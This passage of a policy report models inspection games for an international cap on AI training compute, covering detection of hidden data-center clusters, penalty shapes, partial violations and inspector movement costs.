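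The danger is that the information used for monitoring can give the other side a military advantage "by revealing other capabilities or targets", according to a summary of a seminar by Vaynman in the Belfer Center's *Emerging Technology and the Transparency-Security Tradeoff in Arms Control*. A rival would know from a register of data centers where to strike, and visits could reveal which chips serve the military.

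Some proposals depend on that exposure. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) raises the idea of banning data centers in bunkers or on submarines, partly because threats of sabotage deter secret AI projects only if other countries can find and reach them. Coe and Vaynman's argument suggests that the countries with the most to lose from sabotage would be the least willing to accept such a ban.

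Gan acknowledges that the model leaves out this security cost. With a 12-month window, the countries can agree at the start only if monitoring costs less than about 47μ in total. The resources already cost 27μ, so a security cost above about 20μ would rule out any agreement.

### Choosing how far to exceed a limit

In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) let the players choose the size of a violation. Two firms each set a speed of development between 0 and 1 at every moment. A safety threshold rises at a fixed speed g below 1. While the more advanced firm is above the threshold, both firms risk a disaster that would end their profits. They cooperate by "pacing", which means keeping their capabilities exactly at the threshold.

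There is no inspector. Each firm sees its rival's progress when the rival releases its model, after a lag L. If a firm sees any departure from pacing, it races at full speed. A firm that cheats at full speed can therefore build a lead of L(1 − g) before its rival reacts.

Whether pacing can last depends on how dangerous racing is. Suppose that the risk of disaster per unit of time is the same at any distance above the threshold. With one set of values that Fudenberg and Koh use for profits, discounting and the speed of safety progress (g = 1/2), their equations give these limits:

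| Risk of disaster above the threshold, per unit of time | Longest lag at which pacing can last |
|---|---|
| Below 0.5 | None |
| 0.6 | 0.09 |
| 0.75 | 0.27 |
| 0.9 | 0.61 |
| 1.0 or more | Any lag |

One unit of time is how long a firm working at full speed takes to raise its capability by one unit. The more both firms fear a disaster, the less they need to see of each other's work.

In the middle range, where the lag matters, cheating is all or nothing. The rival responds the same way to a breach of any size, so its response works like a flat penalty. Fudenberg and Koh show that cheating at full speed then does at least as well as any slower path.

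Partial violations can appear when the risk grows with the distance above the threshold. Fudenberg and Koh also consider a firm that starts with a lead and can see its rival's progress immediately. If the risk above the threshold is constant, the leader either stops to let its rival catch up or races forever. If the risk rises in proportion to the distance, the accumulated risk grows with the square of the time spent racing, and the leader may race for a while and then pause. This resembles the smuggler's partial load under a convex penalty, except that nobody imposes the risk of disaster and it falls on both firms. An inspectorate can set penalties that rise with the excess, but it can't change how dangerous a small excess is.

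An earlier paper, Fudenberg and Koh's *Racing to Ruin* (2026), concerns news of compliance instead of news of cheating. Two firms race until they choose to stop, and a firm that stops can't restart. The other firm learns of the stop after a random delay. If the news arrives too slowly, racing forever can be an equilibrium, even when it would not be one if firms saw each other's decisions immediately. But when firms are only moderately confident that their rival is rational, faster news can tempt each to wait for the other to stop first. Inspectors may therefore need to confirm compliance by both sides at the same time.

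### Many sites and several run sizes

None of these games includes a choice of sites. In *Detection of dark compute via grid-side power monitoring*, Parshall (2026) examines how many places in the United States inspectors would have to visit to find training runs spread across small hidden clusters. The paper covers many sites and several run sizes, but it calculates detection probabilities instead of solving a game.

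A cluster of 16 H100s uses about 26 kW including cooling, roughly as much as 20 homes, and runs day and night. Parshall finds that power companies could usually recognize such a cluster if it had its own meter. A violator would do better to hide it behind the meter of a business that uses at least five times as much power, and about 235,000 sites in the country are large enough. Monitoring power use relies on trustworthy meter data, so it suits a government checking companies on its own territory better than one checking a rival state.

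Inspectors then visit possible hosts at random, and finding one cluster exposes the run. The first three columns of this table come from Parshall, for clusters of 16 chips and a two-year search in which inspectors always find a hidden cluster when they visit it. The last two columns follow from the same assumptions.

| Size of run | Hidden sites needed | Inspections a year for a 95% chance of detection | Inspections a year for a 20% chance | Chance of detection with 2,649 inspections a year |
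|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10²⁵ FLOP | 13 | 24,112 | About 2,000 | 26% |
| 10²⁶ FLOP | 131 | 2,649 | About 200 | 95% |
| 10²⁷ FLOP | 1,313 | 267 | About 20 | Nearly 100% |

For comparison, the US workplace safety agency does about 30,000 inspections a year. A run of 10²⁴ FLOP, the cap in the MIRI draft, would need only two hidden sites, and 2,649 inspections a year would have about a 4% chance of finding it.

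The 20% column matters because deterrence can take far fewer visits than reliable detection. Parshall's test for deterrence has the same form as the threshold in the border patrol game, gain/(gain + penalty). If the penalty is four times the gain, a 20% chance of detection is enough, and about 200 inspections a year would deter a run of 10²⁶ FLOP. A smaller run is harder to find, but it is probably worth less, so a lower chance of detection might deter it. Parshall doesn't estimate how the gain changes with the size of the run, so the calculation can't be used to predict which size a violator would choose.

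The violator can also choose the size of each cluster. For a run of 10²⁶ FLOP, using 18 sites with 128 chips each lowers the number of inspections needed for a 95% chance of detection from 2,649 a year to 1,627. Using a single site with 2,048 chips lowers it to 329, because fewer than a thousand businesses use enough power to hide a cluster that large. Small clusters are the hardest to find by random inspection, but they require more than a hundred cooperative hosts.

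Parshall counts visits but not the travel between them. A random draw from 235,000 addresses would send inspectors back and forth across the country. Grouping the visits by region would save travel, but a violator who kept every cluster in one region would escape detection whenever the inspectors visited a different region.

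## Testing the border result on a compute cap

When the penalty is linear or concave, the border patroller visits each site she covers with probability r/(r + C(1)), at which smuggling is no longer profitable. If a full load earns r = 1 and the penalty for being caught with one is C(1) = 4, that probability is 0.2.

A compute cap could break four of the assumptions behind this rule. Darlington and colleagues assume that a violation ends in the period when it begins, that each site has its own violator, that a visit always detects a violation, and that gains are proportional to the size of the violation. The calculations in this section are original to this report unless a source is named. They keep the gain from a full excess at 1 and the full penalty at 4, and they assume that a developer loses the gain if caught.

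### Runs that last several periods

Inspectors can visit data centers with existing methods, but *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) notes that such visits are labor-intensive and cannot provide continuous monitoring. A run that lasts for months would give inspectors several chances to visit. If they visit a site with probability π = 0.2 in each period, independently, the chance of at least one visit during a six-period run is 1 − 0.8⁶, or 0.74. Deterrence requires only a 0.2 chance of a visit over the whole run, so π = 0.037 would be enough. If the chips keep records for six periods after the run ends, the chance of detection at π = 0.2 rises to 0.93.

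How long a covert run lasts depends partly on the pace of progress, because a later run with better chips and algorithms can overtake a slow one. Parshall applies a rule under which the longest run worth starting is one divided by the combined yearly growth rate of hardware value, algorithmic efficiency and spending. That is about 4.5 months at current rates, and would be about two years under a treaty that slowed all three. If inspectors can visit once a month, a 0.009 probability of a visit each month is enough to give a 20% chance of detecting a two-year run. A treaty that slows progress therefore makes long covert runs more attractive but also easier to deter.

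These figures assume that visits are independent, but under the border schedule they are not. In the six-site example with a linear penalty, the patroller lingers near her last location. Suppose a violation lasting six periods begins at site 1, an end of the line. Under the published schedule, the probability that she visits site 1 during the violation is 0.18 if she was last at site 3 and 0.08 if she was last at site 6. Both are below the 0.2 needed for deterrence. An inspectorate facing long runs would have to set a target for the whole run and check that its schedule meets that target from every starting point.

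Some violations would still fit into one period. A declared data center with 10,000 H100s could pass the MIRI cap in just over two days, so the original assumption suits that case well.

Longer runs also make the developer's past matter. Suppose a run is worth nothing until it is complete, leaves no records, and faces a visit probability of 0.1 in each period. With n periods left, the developer's expected payoff from finishing is

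0.9ⁿ − 4(1 − 0.9ⁿ) = 5 × 0.9ⁿ − 4.

This is −1.34 for six periods and 0.05 for two. A developer would not start a six-period run at that visit probability, but a developer that had already reached the last two periods, perhaps because inspections had lapsed for a while, would finish the run. Records on the chips would give it more reason to continue, because stopping would not remove the evidence.

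In the border game, only the patroller's choices change the state, so a smuggler can ignore the future. Under a compute cap, the developer's progress is also part of the state, and the inspector usually can't observe it. Gan avoids this by assuming that a country which secretly advances stays committed until the outcome. That keeps the game small, but it rules out a developer that pauses when inspectors are near.

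### Several sites under one developer

When the patroller can't cover the whole border, she leaves some sites unprotected. From site 3 in the same example, she never moves to site 1 or site 6 on her next turn, and the smuggler at each of those sites gains 1. The loss is limited because the smugglers can't use each other's sites.

A single developer with access to all six sites would put its violation wherever the inspector was least likely to go, so covering five sites well would achieve nothing if the sixth was open. Ignoring movement costs, the inspector does best to visit all six equally often. A full violation at one of them then has an expected payoff of 1 − 5/6, or 0.17, compared with 1 at a site the inspector never visits. With five sites, equal visits reduce the payoff to zero. Article V of the MIRI draft would gather nearly all AI chips into monitored facilities, which Scher and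 colleagues intend to make monitoring easier. It would also bring the number of sites closer to what a given number of inspectors could cover.

A developer could also spread one run across several sites. If finding any part exposes the whole run, splitting it between two of the six sites raises the chance of detection from 1/6 to 1/3 and lowers the developer's expected payoff to −0.67. Splitting therefore makes sense only if small clusters are much harder to find, or if there are so many possible hosts that inspectors rarely reach any of them.

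The threshold then applies to the whole run instead of each site. In Parshall's example of a 10²⁶ FLOP run, the developer hides 131 small clusters among about 235,000 possible hosts. If inspectors have a 0.17% chance of visiting each host over two years, they have a 20% chance of finding at least one cluster. Applying the border rule site by site would require a 20% chance of visiting each host, which would take more than a hundred times as many inspections.

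### What a visit detects

If a visit detects a violation with probability λ regardless of its size, the border result still holds and the threshold rises to 0.2/λ, much as in the basic inspection game.

The chance that a visit detects a violation can depend on how long the inspectors or their instruments stay. In *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026) simulated a power meter outside the operator's control. When the operator did not try to hide the training, their method recognized at least 96% of training runs from five minutes of readings. Against the most effective disguise they tested, it detected 44% of runs within an hour, 75% within six hours and 87% within a day. By the formula above, the threshold for visits would be 0.45 if the meter stayed for an hour and 0.23 if it stayed for a day.

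Longer visits could therefore partly replace frequent ones, but most of the runs that escaped detection for a day would have escaped this test however long it continued. The disguise also nearly doubled the compute needed for the same result, which reduces the developer's gain. The main weakness of the evidence is that the readings came from a model of a data center. Other regular workloads could also set off the alarm.

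All-or-nothing behavior is less certain when detection depends on the size of the excess. Baker and colleagues warn that methods based on sampling and approximation may not reliably distinguish small violations from statistical noise. They also suggest that inspectors respond to ambiguous evidence in steps, first asking for an explanation and then moving to a focused investigation, a temporary pause of the chips or a partial penalty. Small excesses would probably produce the most ambiguous evidence, so they would bring a lower chance of detection and a milder penalty. Both effects make the expected penalty more convex.

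### What an excess is worth

Proportional gains are doubtful too, since extra compute buys a diminishing lead in time unless some capability appears only at a certain scale.

The inspector's losses may grow at a different rate from the developer's gains. Darlington and colleagues designed their model for borders where a single successful smuggler is not a catastrophe, but one very large covert run might be. If the harm rises with the square of the excess, a constant excess of half the maximum does half as much harm on average as a coin flip between full excess and none. An inspector might therefore prefer a penalty that leads to partial violations, even if it deters fewer violations.

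### Four cases at the same visit probability

Changing the penalty, the detection probability or the gain, while keeping the rest of the border game the same, shows how easily the all-or-nothing result fails. In the original game, the penalty is 4a and the visit probability π is 0.2, so every excess has an expected payoff of zero. The four cases below use the same visit probability.

With the convex penalty C(a) = 4a², the developer's payoff is 0.8a − 0.8a², which is highest at a = 0.5. As on the border, the developer still exceeds the cap by some amount at every π below 1.

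Adding a linear part to the convex penalty makes full compliance possible. With C(a) = a + 3a², the penalty for a full violation is still 4. At π = 0.2, the payoff is 0.6a − 0.6a², so the best excess is again 0.5. In general, the best excess is (1 − 2π)/(6π), which reaches zero at π = 0.5.

**A flat penalty with size-dependent detection.** The penalty is 4 for any breach, and a visit detects an excess of a with probability a. The developer's payoff is a(1 − πa) − 4πa, or 0.2a − 0.2a² at π = 0.2. The best excess is again 0.5, and it falls to zero at π = 0.25. The violation is partial because a larger excess is both more likely to be detected and worth more to the developer, so the expected loss of the gain, πa², rises with the square of the excess. The expected penalty, 4πa, is linear and would not produce a partial violation by itself.

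**Diminishing gains.** If the gain is √a and the penalty is 4a, the payoff is 0.8√a − 0.8a and the best excess is 0.25. Substituting b = √a turns this into the convex case, 0.8b − 0.8b², so the developer chooses half of the maximum gain, which takes only a quarter of the maximum excess.

| Case | Full excess is best up to | Best excess at π = 0.15 | At π = 0.20 | At π = 0.30 | No excess from |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
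| Border game: gain a, penalty 4a | π = 0.20 | 1 | Any | 0 | π = 0.20 |
| Penalty 4a² | π = 0.11 | 0.71 | 0.50 | 0.29 | Only at π = 1 |
| Penalty a + 3a² | π = 0.13 | 0.78 | 0.50 | 0.22 | π = 0.50 |
| Flat penalty of 4, detection probability a | π = 0.17 | 1 | 0.50 | 0 | π = 0.25 |
| Gain √a, penalty 4a | π = 0.11 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.09 | Only at π = 1 |

If the cap is 10²⁴ FLOP and the largest hidden run is 5 × 10²⁴ FLOP, an excess of 0.5 means a run of 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP.

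The cases differ in how far they depart from the border result. With a flat penalty and size-dependent detection, partial violations appear only when the visit probability π is between 0.17 and 0.25, and an inspector who aims slightly above the old threshold still gets full compliance. With the penalty 4a², the inspector cannot get full compliance. The difference comes from the developer's incentive to exceed the cap by a small amount. With a proportional gain and certain detection, a convex penalty deters every excess only if π is at least r/(r + C′(0)), where C′(0) is the slope of the penalty at the cap. That slope is 0 for 4a² and 1 for a + 3a². The border formula uses the full penalty C(1) instead of C′(0), so an inspectorate that applied it to a convex penalty would expect compliance at too low a visit probability.

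The square root exaggerates the problem because its slope is infinite at zero, which makes the first few operations above the cap extremely valuable. Measuring the gain as a lead in time is more realistic. If the largest hidden run is five times the cap, that gain is ln(1 + 4a)/ln 5. With a penalty of 4a and π = 0.2, the developer's best choice is a = 0.37, a run of about 2.5 times the cap, and the developer complies fully once π reaches 0.38. Partial violations still occur, but the inspector can deter them with about twice as many visits as the border formula suggests.

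### One inspector and two sites

Movement costs affect the inspector's side of the game. Suppose there is a single period and two sites, A and B, each with a different developer. The inspector starts at A and pays m to move to B. The inspector visits B with probability π and A with probability 1 − π. As in the border game, the inspector loses whatever the developers gain and benefits from the penalties they pay.

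Let U(π) be a developer's best expected payoff when the visit probability is π. The inspector then chooses π to minimize

U(π) + U(1 − π) + mπ.

When the inspector visits a site slightly more often, the developer there loses its gain and pays the penalty slightly more often. Each unit of visit probability is therefore worth a + C(a) to the inspector, where a is the developer's current excess. The inspector should shift visits from A to B as long as this value is higher at B than at A by more than m.

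With a penalty of 4a, the developer at B chooses full excess until π reaches 0.2. Each unit of visit probability is worth 1 + 4 = 5 up to that point and nothing beyond it. The developer at A already complies, since the inspector stays there with a probability of at least 0.8. The inspector therefore moves with probability 0.2 whenever m is between 0 and 5, and never moves if m is above 5. (At m = 0, any probability from 0.2 to 0.8 is equally good.)

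With a penalty of 4a², the excess at B is (1 − π)/(8π), as on the border, and the value of a further visit falls gradually as π rises. Substituting this excess into a + 4a² gives (1/π² − 1)/16 for B. The same formula for A has 1 − π in place of π. Setting the difference equal to m gives

m = (1/π² − 1/(1 − π)²)/16.

The probability of moving is 0.5 at m = 0, 0.3 at m = 0.57 and 0.2 at m = 1.46. The formula holds until the visit probability π falls to 1/9, at m = 4.98. The developer at B chooses full excess when π is below 1/9, and the probability of moving then drops steeply to zero at m = 5.

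The same method gives π = 1/(2√(1 + 3m)) for the penalty a + 3a², and π = 1/(2√(4 + m)) for the flat penalty with size-dependent detection. The case with a gain of √a has the same solution as the case with a penalty of 4a².

| Movement cost m | Penalty 4a | Penalty 4a² | Penalty a + 3a² | Flat penalty, detection probability a |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.20 | 0.45 | 0.44 | 0.25 |
| 0.5 | 0.20 | 0.31 | 0.32 | 0.24 |
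| 1 | 0.20 | 0.24 | 0.25 | 0.22 |
| 2 | 0.20 | 0.17 | 0.19 | 0.20 |
| 4 | 0.20 | 0.12 | 0.14 | 0.18 |
| Above 5 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Tsodikovich and colleagues found that a small change in movement costs seldom changes the best schedule, and the constant 0.2 in the second column fits that finding. Their proof assumes that both sides have a finite number of options, and they add that the opponent's best strategy generally does change continuously with those costs. Here the developer at B violates with probability m/5, so raising m from 1 to 2 doubles that probability without changing the inspector's schedule. If the penalty is strictly convex, the developer has a continuous range of useful options, and the inspector's schedule no longer stays constant as m changes.

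Using the wrong rule adds the most loss when the travel cost m is low. Suppose the penalty is 4a² but the inspector moves with probability 0.2, the value given by the linear rule. At m = 0.1, the total loss is 0.22, compared with 0.11 for the best schedule. At m = 1, the two losses are nearly equal, at 0.40 and 0.395.

These results also depend on the inspector gaining as much from a penalty as the developer loses. In an AI agreement, sanctions might bring the inspecting side no benefit. Suppose instead that the inspector commits to a schedule first and loses only the excess it fails to catch. With a penalty of 4a, it should move with a probability just above 0.2 as long as m is below 5, because it loses about 0.2m by deterring a violation and 1 by leaving B open. With a penalty of 4a², the probability of moving falls smoothly from 0.5 to about 0.2 as m rises, then drops to zero at m = 2.97.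 The convex penalty therefore removes the plateau in this version too, but it no longer removes the sudden drop.

### How large m would be

The movement cost m is the ratio of the cost of one move to the value of a full excess, which the model assumes is the same for the developer and the inspector. Nobody has measured either number for a compute treaty, but rough figures are enough to show the scale of m.

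The cost of training gives a low estimate of the gain, because a developer would not normally pay more for a run than it expected the run to be worth. A full excess of 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP would take about 2.2 million hours on an H100 at half its peak speed, which would cost $4.4 million at an assumed $2 an hour. *The rising costs of training frontier AI models* (2024) estimates that the hardware and energy for OpenAI's GPT-4 cost $40 million. It also reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, expected developers to spend close to $1 billion on a single run that year.

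The IAEA's budget, at about €13,000 (roughly $15,000) per inspector per day in the field, gives a generous estimate of the cost of a move. At that rate, a trip on which four inspectors spend two days traveling costs about $120,000.

A shutdown during an inspection could cost more. According to *The Cost and Network Limits of Space-Based AI Compute* (2026), a 1 GW data center costs $35–60 billion to build and about $1 billion a year to operate. With the construction cost spread over five years, an idle day costs $22–36 million, or $220,000–360,000 for 10 MW of chips at the same cost per watt.

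Secrecy could also make moves expensive. Scher and Thiergart suggest giving inspectors temporary access to a developer's code so they can learn what permitted work looks like from the outside. To prevent leaks, those inspectors might have to live on site, with limits on their communication with their home country. If a team of four had to remain isolated for six months before it could go elsewhere, the isolation would cost about $11 million at the same daily rate.

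| Cost of one move | m if a full excess is worth $4.4 million | m if it is worth $40 million | m if it is worth $1 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two days of travel for four inspectors | 0.03 | 0.003 | 0.0001 |
| One-day shutdown of 10 MW of chips | 0.05–0.08 | 0.006–0.009 | 0.0002–0.0004 |
| Six months of isolation for four inspectors | 2.5 | 0.27 | 0.01 |
| One-day shutdown of a 1 GW data center | 5–8 | 0.5–0.9 | 0.02–0.04 |

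Ordinary travel costs barely change the inspector's probability of moving. Even at the lowest estimate of the gain, m is 0.03, and under a penalty of 4a² the inspector would move with probability 0.49 instead of 0.50. If a full excess is worth $40 million, a trip would have to cost about $58 million to lower that probability to 0.2. In the six-site border example, by contrast, a move to the next site costs as much as a full load is worth, and a move of three sites costs nine times as much.

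The largest ratios in the table assume that a developer uses a 1 GW data center for an excess worth only $4.4 million. This is unlikely, since the site could perform that much computing within hours. Training costs also exclude the strategic value of a lead and the harm to other countries, and that harm could be far greater than the training costs or the strategic value. Including both in the stakes would make m smaller.

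The two-site game also leaves out travel time, which could matter even when trips are cheap.

### Access and setup in place of travel

Tsodikovich and colleagues point out that in computer security, the cost of a switch can be server downtime or staff time instead of distance. The costs of entering a data center could also count as switching costs if they arise only when inspectors arrive from somewhere else, as is the case for security checks, new equipment and a period of isolation. The mathematics of the two-site game stays the same.

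Other costs arise on every visit, wherever the inspector was before. If a day of inspection costs the same at A and B, that cost doesn't affect the choice between them. If B is more expensive, perhaps because it is a military site, the difference discourages visits to B even when the inspector is already there. The schedule then doesn't depend on where the inspector was last. The cost of code access is partly of this kind, because Scher and Thiergart expect inspectors to need access again whenever a developer introduces a new type of workload.

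The host would usually bear the cost of a shutdown, so the inspector would take it into account only if the inspectorate paid compensation. The cost would not change the developer's best excess either, since the developer can't prevent a visit by complying. But it could make a country less willing to accept inspections at all, as in Gan's model. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) proposes narrower visits, in which inspectors check randomly chosen chips or racks for signs of tampering with remote monitoring. Stopping 1% of a 1 GW data center for a day would cost about as much as stopping all of a 10 MW one.

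Entry costs also do not depend on the inspector's previous location. On the border, planning ahead helps the patroller avoid finishing at a remote end. If every data center is alike and costs the same to enter, no location is a better starting point for the next move. The inspector then gains nothing by planning several moves ahead, and only the cost of the next entry matters.
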